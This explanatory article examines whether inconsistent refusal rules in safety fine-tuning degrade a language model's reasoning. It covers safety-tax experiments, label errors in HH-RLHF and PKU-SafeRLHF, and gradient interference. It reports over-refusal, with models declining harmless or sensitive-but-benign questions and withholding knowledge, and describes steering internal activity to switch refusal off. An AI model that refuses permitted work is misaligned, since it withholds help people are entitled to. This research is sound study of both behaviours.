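# Can inconsistent refusal rules in fine-tuning degrade a model's general reasoning?

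## What refusal training is and how its rules become inconsistent

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers who release such models as assistants teach them to decline some requests, such as a request for a stranger's home address. They do this through fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. A refusal rule is the pattern that determines which requests the model should decline. Some developers write the rule down, but often it is only implicit in the examples.

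Refusal rules are often inconsistent. Two people may label the same request differently, or a written policy may contain conflicting requirements. This inconsistency causes the model to refuse the wrong requests. It might also make the model worse at tasks unrelated to the refused topics, such as algebra or programming. Few studies have tested this directly, and much of the evidence cited in the debate comes from related questions.

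### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that the resulting base model continues text instead of answering it. Given a quiz question about the capital of Italy, it may produce another quiz question. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, compared models at successive stages and found that they almost never refused before instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions and good responses) and refused reliably after it. Instruction tuning also increased over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests, often because they resemble ones it has learned to refuse.

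Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning in which the developer collects prompts with model responses and trains the network to reproduce the responses word by word. To teach refusal, the developer pairs an unwanted request with a text that declines it. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which documents the training data of an open family of models, lists a "safety and non-compliance" subset within the supervised mix. Such examples often omit the reason for the refusal. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) gathered 8,650 refusals from public datasets and sorted them by motive, separating what an assistant should not do (break the law, expose private data) from what it cannot do (draw a picture, know tomorrow's news). Four annotators independently classified 501 of them and agreed unanimously on a single category in only 27% of cases, partly because many refusals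 gave no reason. The researchers had deliberately picked unusual examples, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher. Still, when a refusal gives no reason, a model trained on it can infer the reason only from the request.

In preference tuning, an annotator, who may be a person or another model, compares two answers to the same prompt and marks one as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses these choices to train a second network, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The usual assumption, which *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) also adopts, is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where the logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant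 towards answers with higher scores, which rewards refusals where annotators favoured them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs less compute because it drops the reward model and trains directly on the pairs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) gives the loss for one pair as −log σ(β(Δchosen − Δrejected)). Each Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability relative to a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how strongly the model is penalised for drifting from that reference. At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. A higher loss means training has moved the model towards the rejected answer.

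Reinforcement learning can also use a reward from a program that checks the result, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one. No such program can settle whether a request deserved a refusal, so developers rely on learned reward models or on graders with a written policy. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for help within safe limits, instead of using a yes-or-no refusal boundary. With a graded reward, developers have fewer sharp boundaries to misplace, though a grader can still treat similar cases differently.

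Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train this habit directly. The open recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, starts with supervised fine-tuning on long thinking traces, then uses contrasting pairs, and then reinforcement learning. Deliberative alignment trains models to reason about refusal in the chain of thought. In the version that *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes, a strong reasoning model receives a request and the relevant safety policy, then writes a chain of thought and a response. A weaker model learns to imitate both, and reinforcement learning often follows. *STAR-1* (2025) applies the idea with a separate policy for each of eight categories of harm. These training examples include a reason, which bare refusals lack. Because refusal data and mathematics data both shape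 how the model writes its steps, a senseless policy could affect the steps it relies on for mathematics.

### General reasoning and its usual tests

General reasoning here means performance on multi-step problems unrelated to the refused topics. Researchers usually measure it with a few standard question sets and with coding tasks scored by running the model's code against tests.

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong secondary-school students with fifteen problems per paper, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer.
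- GPQA asks multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard even for skilled non-specialists with web access.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 competition problems, from algebra to number theory, that call for a worked-out final answer.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
- MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, in four-option questions, and tests knowledge at least as much as reasoning.

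A model's score on these tests can fall after refusal training even if its reasoning is no worse. A year's two AIME papers contain thirty problems in total, so a single problem changes the score by more than three percentage points. A model that refuses a GPQA chemistry question because it resembles a forbidden one also scores zero on that question, just as if it had reasoned badly. A lower score therefore shows a loss of reasoning only if someone has checked that the model still attempted the questions.

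### Four kinds of inconsistency

An assistant might refuse questions about the dose of ibuprofen but answer the same questions about paracetamol, even though both are common over-the-counter painkillers with the usual dose printed on the packet. Several quite different sets of training data could produce this behaviour, and what a learner could predict depends on the set.

The data may contain contradictory labels, where the same or an equivalent request sometimes gets a refusal and sometimes an answer. For example, "How much ibuprofen can an adult take in a day?" might appear many times, with a refusal in 60% of the copies, while the same question about paracetamol always gets an answer. No rule based on the request fits every example. The best a model can do on the ibuprofen question is give refusal a probability of 0.6, which still leaves an average loss of −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or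 about 0.67, on each such decision. More examples of the same kind do not reduce this loss. The model can get below it on the training set only by memorising incidental differences in wording between the copies.

An arbitrary rule might, for example, require a model to refuse every question about ibuprofen and answer every question about paracetamol. The drug's name perfectly predicts whether to refuse, so the training loss can fall to zero. But the rule has no rationale that extends to similar cases. Danger doesn't explain it, because a paracetamol overdose can destroy the liver. The training examples therefore don't establish how the model should treat naproxen, a third painkiller, and its response depends on how broadly it applies the rule.

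A hidden-basis rule depends on information the model doesn't have. Suppose one annotator refuses all ibuprofen questions and a colleague answers them. Anyone who knew which of the two had handled an example could predict its label, but the model gets only the text, so the labels look contradictory to it. The text may still contain a clue. If the first annotator worked mostly on questions from one website, the model may learn to refuse questions phrased like that site's. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such unseen influences "hidden context" and counts disagreement between annotators among them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the standard pipeline assumes that pooling the votes of disagreeing annotators recovers a true signal. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) objects that some disagreements are legitimate on both sides, and that pooling them into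 one target hides this from the learning system.

A rule-principle conflict arises when the developer also teaches a general principle that the refusal rule contradicts, for instance that the assistant should give adults the safety information on a medicine's packet. The model can predict the label for the plain ibuprofen question because it has seen that case, but it cannot predict whether the rule or the principle applies to a borderline case, such as a nurse who asks about ibuprofen for a patient.

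These kinds of inconsistency can overlap, since the ibuprofen rule may be arbitrary and also contradict a principle, but fixing one may not fix another. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes a system that labels preference data from explicit rules. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, confirmed that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case, so the rules cannot clash. "Refuse for ibuprofen, answer for paracetamol" would still pass the check, because its two halves apply to different questions.

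### Contradictions in written specifications

Some developers publish the principles behind their training. The most detailed public example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for weak points in such documents by forcing choices between values. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests for which an assistant cannot fully honour both. Twelve models from four companies answered over 300,000 of these requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a given value) to 6 (strongly for it). On more than 70,000 requests, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models.

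The researchers then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using a majority vote of three AI judges. The judges flagged all five models' answers as violations or as unclear in 1.1% of random scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios on which the models disagreed strongly. Within that second group, the rate was 0.7% at the low end of disagreement and 9.7% at the high end. One model's failure may come from its training, but when five models give different answers and all fail, it is more likely that the document leaves no acceptable answer. In one such case, refusing broke the Model Spec's instruction to assume best intentions, while complying broke its safety restrictions, which is a rule-principle conflict.

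The judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to different readings of the document rather than carelessness. Language models now supply much of the training signal for written specifications. A developer who used these three judges as labellers would create a hidden-basis rule, because the label would depend on which judge had read the example.

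Disagreement between models is indirect evidence about a document, however. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, note that models may disagree because of their training, and that they won't disagree over a contradiction they all resolve the same way. The researchers examined the text itself, using the Model Spec's version of 18 August 2026. They split it into 405 rules, each with the condition under which it applies and the behaviour it demands. They counted two rules as inconsistent if the rules have equal authority and some concrete situation triggers both, but no response could satisfy both, even given the document's own exceptions and examples. To report an inconsistency, a language model had to describe such a situation and argue that the rules conflict in it. It reported 13 candidates, and two human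 reviewers confirmed five.

In one of the five, a user asks for a fictional monologue in favour of slavery. One rule says that the assistant should state clearly that such violations of human rights are wrong, and another says that it should help with creative work without imposing a viewpoint. In another of the five, the assistant must leave alone any text the user did not ask it to change, but must also return code that runs. None of the five involves refusing a dangerous request, and reviewers confirmed no contradictions among the rules of highest authority. When the same model did not have to prove each contradiction, it reported 221, of which reviewers confirmed three; the surrounding text resolved most of the others. The document therefore contains few flat contradictions. Ambiguity about how to apply it is much more common, and it is this ambiguity that carries over into the labels.

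### Label errors in public safety datasets

Safety researchers have widely used two public collections of preference pairs, PKU-SafeRLHF from Peking University and HH-RLHF from Anthropic. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) calls HH-RLHF, released in 2022, the most popular open dataset of its kind. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify each answer in 92,840 of these pairs as safe or unsafe. They kept only the pairs whose chosen answer was safe and whose rejected answer was unsafe, which were 16.0% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 8.0% of the HH-RLHF pairs. GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF as safe.

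These percentages count individual answers, not pairs in which the preference was reversed. The judge also rated only 2.1% of the rejected answers in PKU-SafeRLHF safe, so in most pairs both answers were unsafe and the annotators had picked the milder one. In HH-RLHF it rated only 6.6% of the chosen answers unsafe, so in most pairs both answers were safe. By subtraction from the published figures, an unsafe answer was chosen over a safe one in about 0.3% of pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF and just under 2% in HH-RLHF. Kumar and colleagues describe the PKU labels as "effectively inverted", which fits the example they print but not most of the data.

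Much of the trouble arises because developers misread what the labels mean. Ji and colleagues had annotators rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also mark each answer as safe or unsafe. Their dataset therefore shows when the "safer" of two answers is still harmful, but a developer who trains on the ranking alone discards that information. The model then learns to prefer one harmful answer to another and sees few refusals. In HH-RLHF, an answer may be rejected simply because it is less helpful. In one example, a user asked for a senator's home address. One assistant replied "Sure, what's your question?" and another declined, and the refusal was labeled as the rejected answer.

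HH-RLHF contains real contradictions too. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, searched its 160,800 training pairs for records whose labels conflict with those of similar prompts. They flagged about 8,500 and had an AI arbitrator compare each with its most contradictory neighbour. The arbitrator identified 3,873 flawed records, including some in which raters had preferred a harmful answer to a safe refusal. It also found fault with 14.9% of randomly drawn records. That figure depends on one model's judgement, and when the researchers gave pairs from the separate test set to models from three companies, all three agreed on only 48%.

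Song and colleagues also tracked the loss on flawed and clean records during a DPO run. From a starting value of 0.69, it rose to 0.955 on the flawed records and fell to 0.543 on the clean ones. After training, the model favoured the response labelled as preferred in 41% of the flawed records and 71% of the clean ones. In effect, it learned the convention that most labels followed and went against most of the labels that broke it. Repairing the data raised accuracy on held-out preferences by about half a percentage point. The experiment covered only English chat and did not test mathematics or code.

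Some developers avoid these labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses HH-RLHF only for its prompts and takes the rewards from a separate reward model. Such a model is also trained on someone's preferences, and those could be inconsistent too.

### Four views of the consequences

There are four competing views on how rules like these affect the rest of a model. The first is that refusal training itself reduces reasoning ability, whether or not the rules make sense. This loss is known as the alignment tax or safety tax. The second is that conflicting signals push shared weights in opposite directions, which harms other tasks that depend on those weights. The third is that a large network stores an odd rule as an exception, which affects its answers about ibuprofen but not about algebra. The fourth is that a model infers from its rules what kind of assistant it is meant to be,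 so a rule without a good reason can change its behaviour in cases far from those it was trained on.

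## The view that refusal training costs reasoning ability

If refusal training itself weakens reasoning, teaching a model to refuse questions about nerve gas, and changing nothing else, will make it somewhat worse at algebra, even though the rule is consistent and has a good reason. The refusal examples change weights that the model also uses for algebra, and nothing in them rewards a correct calculation. An arbitrary rule about ibuprofen should do about as much damage, as long as the two sets of examples are equally large and written alike. To find how much of a fall in mathematics scores is due to a policy's contradictions, researchers would then have to subtract the fall that a consistent policy also causes.

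### Definition and history of the alignment tax

The alignment tax is a model's performance before safety training minus its performance afterwards. For reasoning models, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)), where J(θ) is the average score of a model with weights θ on harmless reasoning problems and θ₀ is the weights before safety training. The tax is six points if the score drops from 90 to 84, and zero if it rises from 90 to 92. Because gains count as zero, the average of many such taxes will be positive even if the scores only fluctuate by chance. The plain difference is safer to average because gains can offset losses.

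An early use of the term concerned prompts. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, put a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations before their test questions to make models behave like a helpful assistant. Small models did worse with the prompt, "presumably because they are confused by it". Large models, up to 52 billion parameters, did about as well with it as without it, even when they had to write working Python functions. None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Because this tax came from added text rather than training, it is weak evidence of what happens when training changes the weights.

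Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, trace the trade-off to image classifiers, which lost accuracy when researchers trained them to withstand misleading inputs. They credit Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of the tax in language models, which found that RLHF worsened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models reduced the loss better than the other remedies tested. Wang and colleagues define the safety tax as performance that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice", which assumes the disputed claim that a loss is unavoidable. A later survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), advises against that assumption and concludes that the size of the effect depends on how researchers train and test the model. Sun and colleagues' formula also allows the tax to be zero.

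### The Safety Tax experiment

The most direct evidence that refusal training reduces reasoning ability comes from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model that another team had made by fine-tuning Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model, on worked solutions. They then fine-tuned all its weights in five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals.

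They did this separately with two datasets. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before declining. In DirectRefusal, which Huang and colleagues built, the reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal. Neither dataset contained mathematics or harmless requests. Training on eight high-end graphics processors took about 15 minutes with SafeChain and 10 minutes with DirectRefusal.

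To measure safety, they gave each model 1,000 harmful questions that were not in its training data. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that an automatic classifier labeled harmful. The other columns show the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
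| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |

SafeChain halved the harmful score and lowered the reasoning average by about 7 points. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers and lowered the average by about 31 points. After DirectRefusal, the model solved 214 fewer of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and scored below Qwen-32B-Instruct on all three tests, so ten minutes of refusal training more than cancelled the gains from reasoning training. The larger improvement in safety came with the larger loss in reasoning, as one would expect if making a model safer weakened its reasoning.

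Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more reasoning models built on the same Qwen model, using only GPQA to test reasoning. DirectRefusal lowered DeepSeek32B from 55.56 to 40.40 and LIMO32B from 49.49 to 34.85. SafeChain lowered LIMO32B to 41.41 but DeepSeek32B by only one point, or a couple of questions. Another DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain reasoning, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training on familiar-looking text does less damage. They also note that DeepSeek32B became safer by a smaller margin, with its harmful score falling only from 50.70 to 42.10, so they still see a trade-off. LIMO32B doesn't fit that trade-off, because SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by eight points without making it safer. Its harmful score rose from 29.50 to 30.50.

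Jiang and colleagues, who created SafeChain, had earlier reported that fine-tuning on it improved reasoning on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues found losses on all three of their benchmarks, but they used only 1,000 plain harmful requests from the dataset, so the two teams may have tested quite different training mixtures.

Huang and colleagues also did not include a control in which they fine-tuned a copy of s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmless examples of similar length. Any narrow fine-tuning of this intensity might have lowered the scores, whether or not it taught the model to refuse.

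### Losses with other training methods

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports losses, in a smaller model, s1.1-7B. Fine-tuning on each of three safety datasets, DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT, brought average safety scores to at least 98.4% but reduced reasoning ability. Adding more of this data reduced it further. When the researchers rewrote the examples to resemble the model's own output, the model became about as safe and kept more of its reasoning ability. This supports Huang and colleagues' suspicion about familiar-looking text. It also suggests that much of the loss comes from how the refusals are written, which a developer can change without making the model refuse less.

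Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning and left open whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect. Sun and colleagues tested both. They applied several safety-training methods to DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, then averaged scores on AIME, MATH-500, MMLU and two coding tests. Their main comparison covers six methods besides their own at each of the three sizes, and in 17 of these 18 cases the average was lower than the original model's. When they used PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and rewarded only safe responses, the average fell by 0.9 to 3.8 points.

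The largest of the 17 losses was nine points and the smallest a quarter of a point, all far below the 31 points that s1.1-32B lost with DirectRefusal. Small losses therefore seem common with ordinary methods, while a collapse in reasoning requires something more extreme.

### Lost ability and withheld answers

A refused question scores zero, so a benchmark score equals (1 − *r*) × *a*, where *r* is the share of questions the model refuses and *a* is its accuracy on the rest. Only a fall in *a* suggests lost ability. Even that fall may come from a change in which questions the model attempts, so the fairest comparison uses questions it answers both before and after training.

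Before training, s1.1-32B scored 91.6% on MATH-500. Assuming it refused no problems then and its accuracy on attempted problems did not change, it would have to refuse about 47% of the problems to score 48.8%, as it did after DirectRefusal training, but only about 5% to match its score after SafeChain training. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the models refused benchmark problems. Refusing 47% of competition mathematics problems seems unlikely but possible, because every DirectRefusal example contained the same refusing thought and none showed a harmless request being answered. The model may also have learned to think too briefly to solve hard problems.

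One of Huang and colleagues' examples is similarly ambiguous. They asked s1.1-32B for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word that begins with f. Before safety training, its reasoning led to "follar". After training on SafeChain, its answer was that Spanish has no direct equivalent beginning with f. Huang and colleagues suggest that weaker reasoning may be to blame. Yet the same answer mentions the closely related form "folla" and dismisses it, so the training had not erased the word and may have taught the model to avoid giving it.

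In the January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek reports that its reasoning model R1 scores 63.7% on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while its earlier model V3 scores 68.0%. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to R1's tendency to refuse certain queries after safety reinforcement learning, and says R1 could score over 70% without this training. If R1 correctly answered 70% of the questions it attempted, refusing about 9% of all questions would be enough to produce the lower score.

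R1 still beat V3 on the English version of the test and on mathematics. But the stage that taught R1 to be harmless also rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code, and the report gives no mathematics score from just before it. The stage might have weakened R1's reasoning in some ways while the extra practice made up for the loss. The report does describe a slight drop in performance in an earlier stage, when DeepSeek rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, but that reward had nothing to do with refusals.

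Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, looked for knowledge that models have but withhold, which they call the "alignment veto". They asked 26 models 864 questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa, such as how important family is in people's lives. They classed 47 questions as benign and 29 as sensitive, such as those on gender equality and the acceptance of gay people. Their "safety tax" is the refusal rate on the sensitive questions minus the rate on the benign ones. This compares a model's refusals on two sets of questions, so it does not measure any change in ability.

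By this measure, the average tax was 7.3 percentage points across all 26 models. The instruction-tuned models averaged 11.5 points, and they refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones. But when three people checked 500 responses that an AI judge had labelled as refusals, they found that 136 contained an answer, often a number after a disclaimer. After the researchers automatically relabelled such cases throughout the data, the average across all models fell from 7.3 to 6.2 points. Most of the change came from two long-winded models.

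The results for OLMo-32B come closer to a before-and-after test because this open model has public versions from each stage of training. Zahraei and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it came to the national survey average. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final version, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3% to 35.7%, while accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 0.599 to 0.667. If refusals had counted as zero, the average score would have fallen from about 0.54 to 0.43, even though the answers had improved. In a smaller OLMo model, accuracy also rose on questions that every version had answered, so the improvement there did not come from skipping hard questions.

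The researchers also tried to recover the withheld answers by reading the probability a model assigned to each permitted answer at the point where it began to refuse. On the sensitive questions, these recovered answers scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave openly. This gap is small, and the refused questions may have been easier than the answered ones. The difference also disappeared on a broader set of 222 sensitive questions.

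Their interventions are more convincing. They could move the refusal rate anywhere between 0% and 100% by weakening or strengthening a pattern of internal activity linked to refusal. When they removed the pattern, the model gave the answer it had previously refused to give. In a separate test, they copied internal activity from a question about a country the model would answer for into a question about one it refused. This reversed the decision in 42 of 48 cases, but the test covered only eight questions and one model.

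These experiments make it likely that refusal training can hide knowledge without destroying it. But they don't show what happened to s1.1-32B, because picking a number on an opinion scale takes no multi-step reasoning. To find out, someone would have to count refusals on the mathematics tests and check whether the model could still solve the problems with its refusals suppressed.

### Training that costs little or nothing

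Several recent methods preserve most or all of a model's reasoning ability. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a reasoning model towards refusal so that it writes its own safety examples, then trains the model on those examples. The researchers report a favourable balance of safety and reasoning in two model families, Qwen3 and the smaller DeepSeek models.

Sun and colleagues claim to remove the tax entirely. They mix mathematics and coding problems into the safety training and adjust each training step that would otherwise lower the reasoning score. Compared with the untouched model, their average rose by 1.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.5 points at 14 billion, and fell by 0.7 points at 7 billion. These averages show almost no loss, but the 7-billion model fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. A version with 671 billion parameters lost 1.3 points on MMLU, so a small tax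 remained by their own definition.

The extra practice also makes the result harder to interpret. If refusal training lowers a model's score by three points and practice in mathematics raises it by three, the before-and-after comparison shows no loss. When Sun and colleagues removed the reasoning problems from the 7-billion-parameter model's training, its MATH-500 score fell to 2.2 points below the untouched model's, and its LiveCodeBench score to 9.6 points below. A defender of the view could take this as support, since the safety training did reduce reasoning performance when there was no practice to offset it. A fairer test would compare the model with a copy that got the same practice but no safety examples.

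Reasoning benchmarks can also miss increased refusal of harmless requests, which users would notice. Sun and colleagues tested for this with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The model refused 4.7% of them before their standard safety training and 47.7% after it. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%. A model can become far less willing to help without scoring lower on AIME, because the contest's math problems don't resemble dangerous requests.

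In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods for ten problems in small open models, including compliance with disguised harmful requests. The best methods reduced all ten. The researchers disqualified a method if the model's 95% confidence interval on MMLU, GSM8K or a test of instruction-following fell entirely below the original model's. The results therefore show that safety training can work without a clear loss on these tests, but not that this is typical, because methods that caused such a loss were excluded. A modest loss could also have gone undetected if a test was too imprecise.

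Some developers may be able to improve a model's behaviour before refusal training begins. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. Given a choice between a good and a bad action, the resulting base model chose the bad one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents.

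After further training as assistants, the models with the added documents averaged two to four percentage points lower across seven ability tests. The drop was largest, from 49% to 45%, when Tice and colleagues included the documents throughout pretraining, and the GSM8K score for that version fell from 35% to 30%. When they added the documents only near the end, GSM8K rose slightly, to 36% or 37%, but MMLU fell from 53% to 47%, though they describe MMLU as largely consistent.

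They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be chance. The experiment also tests whether the documents reduce reasoning ability, not whether refusals do. Every model, including the baseline trained without the documents, later went through the same fine-tuning with 150,000 safety examples, so the baseline already includes any loss from that stage.

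## The view that conflicting training signals interfere with each other

If refusal training lowers reasoning scores through shared weights, the damage should depend on how much the weight changes that teach refusal oppose those that teach reasoning. Inconsistent rules don't necessarily increase this damage, because contradictory refusal examples can push the weights in opposite directions without opposing the changes that teach reasoning.

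### Gradients and shared weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. Most models use nearly all of their weights on every text, so there is no separate set for algebra. In each training step, software measures the model's error on some examples as a loss and computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. It then moves the weights θ a small distance in the opposite direction, to θ − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is the step size.

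Let g_R be the gradient of the reasoning loss and g_F the gradient of the refusal loss. A training step on refusal examples alone changes the reasoning loss by about −η(g_R · g_F), where η is the learning rate and the dot product multiplies the gradients entry by entry and adds the results. Learning to refuse therefore improves reasoning if the dot product is positive and interferes with it, making it worse, if the dot product is negative. Researchers often report the cosine similarity instead, which is the dot product divided by the product of the gradients' lengths and ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

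A model with only two weights might have a reasoning gradient of (1, 0) and a refusal gradient of (−0.6, 0.8). The dot product of these gradients is −0.6. A step of size η on the refusal loss alone moves the weights by (0.6η, −0.8η), which lowers the refusal loss by η and raises the reasoning loss by 0.6η. These first-order figures are accurate only for small steps because the gradients change as the weights move.

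A developer can remove the conflicting part by projection, which subtracts from the refusal gradient its component along the reasoning gradient:

g_F − [(g_F · g_R) / (g_R · g_R)] g_R = (−0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)

A step along this new gradient leaves the reasoning loss unchanged to first order. The refusal loss falls by 0.64η instead of η, so the model learns refusal more slowly.

Training on both kinds of example at once also helps. The two gradients sum to (0.4, 0.8), and a step along the sum lowers both losses by 0.4η. But if the refusal gradient were twice as long, the sum would be (−0.2, 1.6) and the reasoning loss would rise by 0.2η. Interference is therefore most harmful when refusal examples dominate the training or make up all of it, as they did when Huang and colleagues' model lost 31 points.

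### What contradictory labels do

Suppose the question about the dose of ibuprofen appears many times in identical words, and a fraction p of the copies has a refusal. If the model refuses with probability q, its average loss on this decision is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this loss with respect to q is (q − p) / [q(1 − q)], which is zero only at q = p, so the model minimizes the loss by refusing at the rate refusals appear in the labels. The loss that remains is the entropy of p, which is 0.693 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm) when half the copies have a refusal, 0.325 when nine in ten do, and zero when all the copies agree.

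Let the model's predicted probability of refusing be q = σ(z), where z is its score for refusing rather than answering and σ is the logistic function. The gradient with respect to z is q − 1 for a copy with a refusal and q for a copy with an answer. If a fraction p of the copies have refusals, the average gradient is q − p, which is zero at the best prediction, q = p. The individual gradients still vary there, with variance p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), or 0.25 when p is one half.

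Each copy's gradient on the weights is one of these numbers times a vector v, which describes how z depends on the weights. The copies have identical wording, so v is the same for all of them. The gradients of refused and answered copies therefore have a cosine of exactly −1, the most extreme conflict possible. But to first order, either kind of copy affects reasoning only if the dot product of v with the reasoning gradient is nonzero, and v does not depend on the labels. If the dot product is nonzero, refusals and answers move the reasoning loss in opposite directions, and these effects cancel on average when q = p.

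Contradictory labels can require less change to the model than consistent ones. If a model initially refuses the ibuprofen question 5% of the time, the average gradient on z is −0.95 when every copy of the question is paired with a refusal, but only −0.45 when half are. With half, the average gradient also reaches zero once the model refuses 50% of the time. If refusal training harms reasoning by changing the weights a lot, evenly split labels might do less damage than consistent ones.

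Contradictory labels leave more noise in the weights than consistent ones, because the gradients from consistent labels fade as the model learns, while those from contradictory labels keep moving the weights back and forth. If a batch contains B independently drawn copies and the reasoning loss has curvature c along v, this noise adds about ½cη²p(1 − p)/B to the reasoning loss per step. Halving the step size cuts the increase to a quarter, and developers usually reduce the step size towards the end of training. Inconsistency could therefore harm reasoning through this noise, but the effect is probably small.

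An arbitrary refusal rule creates a temporary conflict. At first the model represents questions about ibuprofen and paracetamol in much the same way, so training it to refuse one and answer the other produces opposing gradients. Once the model has learned to rely on the drug's name, both gradients shrink and the conflict fades.

### Supervised and reinforcement learning

Conflict between ordinary tasks can reduce a model's ability. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on mathematics, science, code and logic puzzles that involve working out who is lying. They used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and presented the four tasks either mixed together or one after another. The scores are percentages.

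| Training | MATH-500 | MMLU | Logic puzzles | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, tasks in sequence | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Supervised, tasks mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Reinforcement, tasks in sequence | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |
| Reinforcement, tasks mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |

Supervised training in sequence lowered the scores by an average of 23.1% relative to the untrained model, while mixing the tasks raised them by 7.4%. The logic puzzles account for most of the drop, since their score fell by 71% and the others by 5% to 11%. The contrast fits the two-weight example, in which a step on one task alone did harm that a combined step avoided. When Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights of a larger, 7-billion-parameter version, supervised training in sequence also lowered its average score, by 11.7 points,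 while mixed training raised it by 4.7.

They attribute the difference between the two methods to how the weights move. Supervised fine-tuning moved the weights a distance of about 7.4, and reinforcement learning moved them 0.03. The cosine similarity between the weight changes for different tasks had a magnitude of roughly 0.1 to 1 under supervised fine-tuning, and was sometimes negative. Under reinforcement learning, it was around 0.00001.

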